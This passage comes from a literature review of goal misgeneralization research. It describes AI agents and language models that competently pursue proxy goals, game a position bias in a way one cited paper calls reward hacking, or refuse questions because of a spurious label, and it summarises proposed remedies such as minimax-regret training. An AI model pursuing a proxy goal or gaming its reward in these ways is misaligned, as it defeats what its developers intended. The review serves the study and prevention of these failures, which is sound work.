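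The argument depends on the reward model staying wrong while the dynamics model improves, and whether that happens depends largely on the data. If engineers let the agent practice in the new environment and give it the true reward there, both models should improve, and the bias may disappear. If they can only record what happens there, without rewards, only the dynamics model can learn, because the recordings show how the world responds to actions but not which outcomes are valuable. Domain adaptation usually relies on this second kind of data, so a standard remedy for dataset shift would produce the lopsided improvement that Ngo and colleagues worry about.

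On the other hand, if larger models can represent the true reward better, as the 2021 preprint suggested, general improvements in a system may correct its goal as well as its skills. Ngo and colleagues doubt that this will happen by itself. They argue that a model can understand what its developers wanted without adopting it, because training selects for low loss and for whatever the network's inductive biases favor, such as simple goals.

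They conclude that measures which typically improve generalization "may be ineffective or harmful" when the goal is wrong. This hedged claim holds, since such measures would be ineffective in CoinRun and could be harmful with the colored spheres. It is also the most practical reason to distinguish goal misgeneralization from other failures under dataset shift, because it affects what data engineers should collect and what they should repair first.

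A critic can still reply that the argument doesn't need the word "goal". In a system with two separate models, "the reward estimate is biased" means the same thing in ordinary statistical language. The word is harder to replace when a single network chooses actions without a separate reward model, as in CoinRun. Ngo and colleagues extend their argument to such networks by supposing that they may represent outcomes internally and plan towards the ones they favor. They cite studies that found signs of planning in simple games and navigation tasks, but say that how far existing networks plan this way is an important open question.

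## How later papers cite across the two fields

Twelve works from August 2022 to 2026 give a partial picture of how many later researchers cited the older work that the first goal misgeneralization papers left out. The sample includes the best-known attempts to explain or prevent the failure, and newer works that apply the term to their own results or describe something very similar in other words. Any trend is tentative, because seven of the twelve date from 2026. The sample contains no survey of domain generalization and nothing on dataset-shift theory, so it is better evidence of how alignment researchers use the older literature than of what statisticians think of the new term.

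### Papers from 2022 to 2024

Richard Ngo posted the first version of *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* alone in August 2022. Its roughly 60 references include plenty of alignment research but no statistics, and nothing on dataset shift, invariant prediction, causal confusion or shortcut learning. The closest reference is a DeepMind blog post on agents that learned to play many games, which Ngo cites as a sign of progress and for the useful habits the agents picked up. He cites Langosco and colleagues once, for the term "goal misgeneralization". In a footnote he treats it as another name for "inner misalignment", a term from Hubinger and colleagues' theory of mesa-optimizers.

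The gap is a little surprising because Ngo's argument relies on inductive biases, which he calls hard to predict or reason about. A month earlier, the ICML paper had cited Geirhos and colleagues on shortcut learning and D'Amour and colleagues on underspecification, both about why networks prefer some solutions to others. Ngo's first version describes undesirable goals as "robustly correlated" with reward. After Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann joined as co-authors, the text called such links spurious correlations, which is at least a term from the older field. In 2023, Dorn and colleagues went further and named underspecification as a frequent cause of goal misgeneralization.

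In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) took their definition and test from Langosco and colleagues. They trained an agent in the cheese maze for two thirds of its 75 million time steps, then gave GPT-4 samples of the agent's behavior and prompted it for ways the agent might fail elsewhere. In 80% of their queries, GPT-4's response included the point that the cheese couldn't be separated from its location using the training data.

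They then ran the agent in mazes with randomly placed cheese, and GPT-4 judged which run was better in each of about 1,800 pairs. A reward model trained on these judgments replaced the real reward for the rest of the agent's training, which took place in the original mazes. The method improved the test reward for seven sizes of the region where cheese could appear in training, and made no difference for three others. It didn't help when the cheese was always in the corner, presumably because the agent could never go to the corner and miss the cheese.

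This is close to what dataset-shift researchers call domain adaptation. The designers have examples from the new domain but no correct answers for them, and GPT-4 supplies those answers. Nait El Barj and Sautory instead present their method as scalable oversight, an alignment term for using AI systems to help people supervise other AI systems.

Nait El Barj and Sautory also changed one of the conditions for goal misgeneralization. The 2021 preprint required training diverse enough for the agent to learn skills that carry over. Their version requires either a proxy or training that isn't diverse enough. Too little diversity usually produces an incompetent agent, so the new wording blurs the distinction the definition was supposed to draw between incompetent agents and competent agents that pursue the wrong goal.

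### Goal misgeneralization as a choice of training objective

Abdel Sadek and colleagues brought the subject much closer to the mathematics of changing data in 2025. They start from the fact that standard training maximizes average reward over a fixed distribution of levels, so levels that are rare in training hardly count. They propose minimizing regret under the worst possible distribution of levels instead. Regret is the gap between what a policy earns and the most that any policy could have earned:

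$$G^R(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\theta) - V^R(\pi;\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is a level, and $V^R(\pi;\theta)$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ on that level under the goal $R$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

They sort levels by whether the true goal and a proxy require different behavior. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy best for the proxy is also best for the true goal. It is distinguishing if some policy best for the proxy falls short of the best true reward by more than a constant $C$. A share $\alpha$ of the training levels and a larger share $\beta$ of the deployment levels are distinguishing. In Langosco and colleagues' original mazes, $\alpha$ was zero.

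Their first theorem is about standard training, on the realistic assumption that it finds a policy within some small $\varepsilon$ of the best average reward. If $\alpha \leq \varepsilon$, at least one such policy pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment and satisfies

$$V^R(\pi; \Lambda^{\text{train}}) \geq \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi'; \Lambda^{\text{train}}) - \varepsilon, \qquad V^R(\pi; \Lambda^{\text{deploy}}) < \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi'; \Lambda^{\text{deploy}}) - \beta C$$

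where $\Lambda$ stands for a distribution of levels. The proof is short. Take a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere, at the expense of the true goal wherever the two conflict. It loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each of the others, so its average loss in training is at most $\alpha$. In deployment it loses more than $C$ in a share $\beta$ of the levels. With $\alpha = 0.01$, $\beta = 1$ and $C = 0.9$, a loss of at most 0.01 in training becomes a loss of more than 0.9 in deployment.

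The second theorem shows that any policy whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest achievable also earns within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward in deployment, however common distinguishing levels are there. The policies in the theorem can observe the whole level, so a single policy can be optimal in every level, which makes the lowest achievable worst-case regret zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum therefore has at most $\varepsilon$ of regret under every distribution of levels, including the one in deployment.

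#### How the theorems relate to older work

Abdel Sadek and colleagues' first theorem is a version of underspecification with some tolerance. Shah and colleagues' model compares two parameter settings of a network with about the same training score, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues work out how large the difference in score has to be. They prove that a misgeneralizing policy can pass training, but not that training will find it. They say that they study whether the failure is possible and don't model inductive bias.

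A lemma in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) shows, for the case with no tolerance, that if two objectives have exactly the same best policies in every training condition but conflict badly somewhere else, training may produce a capable agent that pursues the wrong one. The agent in the proof has a correct model of everything in its world except the utility function. This is a formal counterpart to Langosco and colleagues' suggestion that capabilities correspond to understanding the environment and goals to understanding the reward.

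The second theorem uses the same min-max form as the out-of-distribution research that the 2021 preprint called "largely complementary". Four years after that preprint, Abdel Sadek and colleagues used an objective closely related to that research's central one as a remedy for goal misgeneralization.

The main change is that the adversary chooses levels for high regret instead of low reward. The paper's appendix shows that maximizing the worst-case reward can still permit goal misgeneralization if some levels offer little reward under any policy. For example, if walls seal off the cheese in a maze, every policy earns zero reward there, so an adversary that looks for low reward can choose this maze every time, and the agent learns nothing. Every policy also has zero regret there, so an adversary that looks for high regret will choose a different maze. In a classification problem that some rule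 solves perfectly, regret equals the error rate, which may be why the distinction gets less attention in supervised learning.

The guarantee depends on designers being able to train the agent in distinguishing levels once those levels have been identified, and on the reward being correct in them. So someone still has to build a simulator in which the cheese can move, but they no longer have to guess which variations matter or how often to include them.

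#### The experiments

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three small grid worlds, each with a mouse in a maze. The cheese is normally in the top left corner in the first world and on a dish in the second. The third is a version of keys and chests, with 3 keys and 10 chests in normal levels and 10 keys and 3 chests in distinguishing levels. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001% to 10%, and included 0% and 100% for comparison.

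They compared three ways of choosing the training levels:

- Domain randomization, the standard method, draws levels from a fixed distribution.
- Prioritized level replay stores the levels where the agent's estimated regret is highest and trains on them again.
- ACCEL does the same but also makes small random edits to the stored levels.

With domain randomization, the mouse pursued the proxy goal in the corner and keys games until about 10% of the training levels distinguished it from the true goal. In the dish game, 1% was enough to prevent this. All the regret-based methods succeeded at 1% in the corner game, and some needed less. The best version of ACCEL performed well in all three games at every share above zero, so one distinguishing level in 100,000 could be enough.

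In that version, an algorithm solved each maze to find the highest possible reward, an advantage that real designers lack. The practical alternative is to use the highest reward the agent has ever earned in a level. In keys and chests, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than domain randomization. An agent rarely earns a high reward by luck when there are only three chests, so the estimate tends to be too low in the levels that matter most.

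If training contained no distinguishing levels, the regret-based methods mostly had nothing to amplify. An exception was a variant of ACCEL that could still prevent the failure because its edits could create such levels, for instance by moving the cheese.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues say that Langosco and colleagues prevented goal misgeneralization in CoinRun by randomizing 2% of levels. A commenter on the Alignment Forum thought this had only cut the failures to a third. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' own results suggest that the share of levels that must be randomized varies a lot between games.

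Regret-based methods and Shimodaira's importance weights both make rare levels count for more, but computing the weights requires knowing how common those levels will be in use. A regret-based algorithm needs only the reward. It finds which levels to emphasize by trial and error, and stops emphasizing a kind of level once the agent has mastered it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues don't cite Shimodaira or draw this comparison.

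### What the 2025 and 2026 papers cite

Abdel Sadek and colleagues do cite other parts of the older literature. They cite Kirk and colleagues' survey on how hard it is to generalize in reinforcement learning, and Geirhos and colleagues for a comparison with shortcut learning. They also cite the 2018 paper that introduced CoinRun, which the ICML paper did not cite.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues cite two more papers, on spurious correlations in classifiers, because these also assume that labels, or rewards, are reliable in the rare cases that matter. One of them, *Just Train Twice* by Liu and colleagues (2021), trains a classifier and then trains a second one with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong. Replaying the levels with the highest regret applies much the same idea to agents.

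Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, draw on a wider range of work. They ask what an agent will pursue in unfamiliar conditions, given everything it was trained on. Their agents learned to find an object of a particular color and shape in a maze, and most then trained on a second object. They tested 108 of these agents in mazes with two objects, using 276 pairs of objects, and recorded which one each agent reached first.

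The agents' choices were consistent. Brown and Young gave every object a score for each agent, and the scores predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of held-out pairs. Shape usually mattered more than color, although Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite in their gem test. The two teams used different networks and images, so neither preference looks like a general rule.

Brown and Young also built a model that predicts these preferences from an agent's training history. In its simplest form, each feature has a value in a list $w$, the goal object's features are a list $\phi$ of ones and zeros, and training on that object changes the values to

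$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \frac{\tau^{-1} - \phi \cdot w}{\lVert \phi \rVert^2}\, \phi$$

where $\tau^{-1}$ is the total value that the goal object has at the end of training. Suppose that is 2 and all the values start at zero. Training on a red diamond gives "red" and "diamond" a value of 1 each. If the agent then trains on a red cross, "red" already provides half of the 2, and the two features share the remaining 1. "Red" rises to 1.5 and "cross" gets only 0.5, although it would have got 1 if the agent had trained on the red cross alone. The full model also lets some features gain value faster than others and lets training on one feature affect another.

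This addresses what an agent learns when several rules fit its training equally well, a question that underspecification leaves open. To answer it, Brown and Young draw on psychology, comparing their model to the Rescorla–Wagner theory of conditioning, in which an animal that already expects food after a light learns little about a bell that later accompanies the light. Like the 2021 preprint, they also cite research on gradient starvation, where learning easy features hinders the learning of others.

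Brown and Young cite de Haan and colleagues' work on causal confusion, which none of the three original papers cites. They use it, together with work by Geirhos and colleagues, to support the point that networks often rely on shortcuts because these are easier to learn. They describe the literature on generalization in reinforcement learning as mostly about capabilities rather than values, a distinction similar to the one the 2021 preprint drew.

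The table compares the complete reference lists of three of these papers.

| Kind of work | Ngo's first version, 2022 | Abdel Sadek and colleagues, 2025 | Brown and Young, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset-shift theory | None | None | None |
| Domain adaptation or generalization | None | None | A review of transfer learning, for background |
| Invariant prediction | None | None | None |
| Causal confusion | None | None | de Haan and colleagues, on why networks use shortcuts |
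| Generalization in reinforcement learning | One blog post, as an example of progress | Kirk and colleagues for the general problem, and the CoinRun and Procgen papers for the games | The same three and others, on how skills generalize |
| Shortcuts and spurious correlations | None | Geirhos and colleagues as a comparison, and two papers on classifiers for a shared assumption | Geirhos and colleagues, and work on gradient starvation |

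### Disagreement about shortcut learning

Later authors cite shortcut learning more often than any other older idea, but they disagree about how it relates to goal misgeneralization. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call the two similar but say that goal misgeneralization emphasizes shortcut reward functions rather than shortcut policies.

In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) give shortcut learning as an example of a capability failure. They contrast it with highly capable behavior that developers didn't intend, for which they cite Langosco and colleagues. Shah and colleagues (2022) had taken almost the opposite view, reinterpreting classifiers that rely on spurious correlations as examples of goal misgeneralization.

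CoinRun is hard to fit into Barzdukas and colleagues' contrast because the agent relies on a shortcut, running to the end of the level, but is clearly capable. "Shortcut learning" describes how a model came to rely on the wrong thing, and "capability failure" describes what it does as a result, so the first can occur without the second. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' formulation allows for this.

The experiments in the 2026 paper isolate competent failure unusually well. Barzdukas and colleagues first trained a small language model to imitate two characters. Alice answered multiple-choice questions with the label "Distribution: A" and refused those with the label "Distribution: B", while Bob did the reverse. The questions themselves were the same. Reinforcement learning on the A questions then raised the model's accuracy on them from 40% to 63% and reduced its accuracy on the B questions from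 40% to zero. Training on the B questions had the opposite effect.

Lack of knowledge can't explain this, because the model could answer the same questions under the other label. But the two characters were built into the model beforehand, so the result is little evidence of how often such failures arise by themselves. The paper also points out that its account doesn't assume planning or intention. One can describe this competent failure fully without mentioning a goal.

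Another of their experiments used labels for the years 2024 to 2027. Training on questions from 2025 taught the model to answer those, and further training on 2026 questions did the same for that year, but accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero throughout. Change over time is one of the oldest examples in the dataset-shift literature. The usual answer is to retrain on recent data, as with a spam filter, but here each round of retraining fixed only the year it covered.

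### The term in neighboring research

Some recent papers use the term "goal misgeneralization" for problems that dataset-shift terms would describe equally well. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), a language model trained on multiple-choice questions with a bias towards answer A learns to choose by position. The paper calls this a language-model instance of goal misgeneralization, and credits Langosco and colleagues with introducing the idea and Shah and colleagues with generalizing it.

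The same paper also says that the literature on language models calls the broader family "reward hacking", and it uses that name in its title. Langosco and colleagues had adopted the 2022 name partly to avoid confusion with badly chosen rewards. "Reward hacking" brings back some of that confusion, even though the reward in this experiment was correct for every training question. "Confounded", also in the title, comes from causal inference, so the paper describes one failure with terms from three fields.

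In the maze experiment by Nait El Barj and Sautory, GPT-4 was supposed to correct the agent's bias, but it chose the run shown second in 56% of pairs. They therefore asked it about every pair in both orders and averaged the answers.

*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) studies a very similar failure in the older vocabulary. During training, factual questions carry a particular cue and the agent usually answers them by searching the web, while mathematical questions require it to run code. When the researchers add the cue to a mathematical question, the agent searches the web. The cue corresponds to the end wall in CoinRun.

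For this the paper uses a framework for group robustness by Sagawa and colleagues (2019). It divides the data into groups by the right answer and the spurious feature, and compares the average error $R_{\text{avg}}$ with the error in the worst group:

$$\Delta_{\text{spurious}} = R_{\text{max}} - R_{\text{avg}}$$

Suppose the cue gives the right answer for 98% of examples and the wrong one for 2%. A model that relies on it entirely has an average error of 0.02 and a worst-group error of 1, a gap of 0.98. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' first theorem, on standard training, describes the same situation, where a low average loss hides failure in rare cases. Minimax regret and worst-group error both address this by looking at the worst case. The gap is easier to calculate than regret, but someone has to name the spurious feature first. The gap also doesn't show whether the model fails competently.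 Here the evidence for that has to come from the agent's behavior, in its orderly choice of the wrong tool.

*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) calls goal misgeneralization a "well-researched" kind of OOD robustness failure, only three years after Dorn and colleagues called it relatively new. Its example is an agent in a grid world called DistShift, whose policy is a decision tree that a person can read. The tree shows that the agent hasn't learned the real task, and the agent gets stuck when the goal or the lava moves. Langosco and colleagues counted getting stuck as a capability failure in their CoinRun experiments. The agent may have gone to the goal's old position and stayed there, which would better fit the term "goal misgeneralization", but "stuck" could describe either kind of failure. Training in varied environments fixed the problem, as it would in both cases.

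*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats the distinction between goals and capabilities as a sensible way to describe behavior, but says that its own work didn't start from it. Its agents generate possible targets and plan how to reach them, but they sometimes treat unreachable targets as reachable. According to the paper, correcting this error reduces both goal and capability failures. Judging whether a target is reachable is a capability, and better judgment makes the agent less likely to choose a bad target.

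This makes the two failures harder to separate than in CoinRun, because an error of skill can lead the agent to the wrong goal. The paper also describes the distinction as one for goal-conditioned agents, which receive a goal as part of their input. Langosco and colleagues' agents received no such input and had to learn from the reward what to pursue.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) examines the original definitions more critically. It notes that Langosco and colleagues formally define when a policy is goal-directed but not when its reward counts as low. Shah and colleagues don't formally set a standard for low reward either, though they report how a random policy does in two of their examples. Abdel Sadek and colleagues measure regret against the best possible policy.

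The choice of baseline can change whether an agent's performance counts as poor. The CoinRun agent does badly compared with one that always collects the coin, but it may do no worse than a random one. The agent that followed a misleading companion between colored spheres did much worse than random movement. A definition based only on "low reward" doesn't distinguish between these two cases.

The table shows how these works relate the new term to older ones.

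| Work | What it does with the term | Related idea it uses |
|---|---|---|
| *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* | Discusses it as another view of its own results | False beliefs about which targets are reachable |
| *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* | Adopts it for an agent that gets stuck | OOD robustness |
| *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* | Proves when it can occur | Objectives that training can't tell apart |
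| Barzdukas and colleagues | Cite Langosco and colleagues for capable but unintended behavior | Shortcut learning, as a contrast |
| *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* | Adopts it for a language model | Reward hacking and confounding |
| *Spurious Tool Use* | Describes a similar failure as a spurious correlation | Group robustness |
| *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* | Criticizes its formal definitions | Reward hacking, as a neighboring problem |

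### Change over time

In this small sample, later papers about goal misgeneralization drew on more of the older research. Underspecification appears in 2023, work on shortcuts and spurious correlations by 2025, and causal confusion in 2026. Researchers also began to use the older ideas for more than background. Abdel Sadek and colleagues adapted a worst-case objective, and Brown and Young used gradient starvation to interpret their results.

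The three complete reference lists omit the dataset-shift theory of Shimodaira and of Ben-David and colleagues, as well as the work on invariant prediction. One likely reason is that this theory is less useful to someone training a deep network than work on shortcuts, which deals directly with what networks tend to learn. Ben-David and colleagues' bound, for example, guarantees nothing in CoinRun. There is less reason to omit invariant prediction, since the remedies in these papers also depend on environments in which the proxy and the true goal diverge.

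Personal connections may be another reason. David Krueger, a co-author of the ICML paper, also co-wrote the papers of 2023 and 2025. Abdel Sadek and colleagues thank Langosco, Shah, Robert Kirk and Jason Brown, and Barzdukas and colleagues thank Brown and Young, whose paper they cite. People who read each other's drafts tend to pass on the same references. The ICML paper cited Kirk's survey and the paper by Geirhos and colleagues in 2022, so later authors could pick them up without searching the older field. It cited nothing on causal confusion, so Brown and Young's reference to de Haan and colleagues is the clearest sign in these papers that someone looked further.
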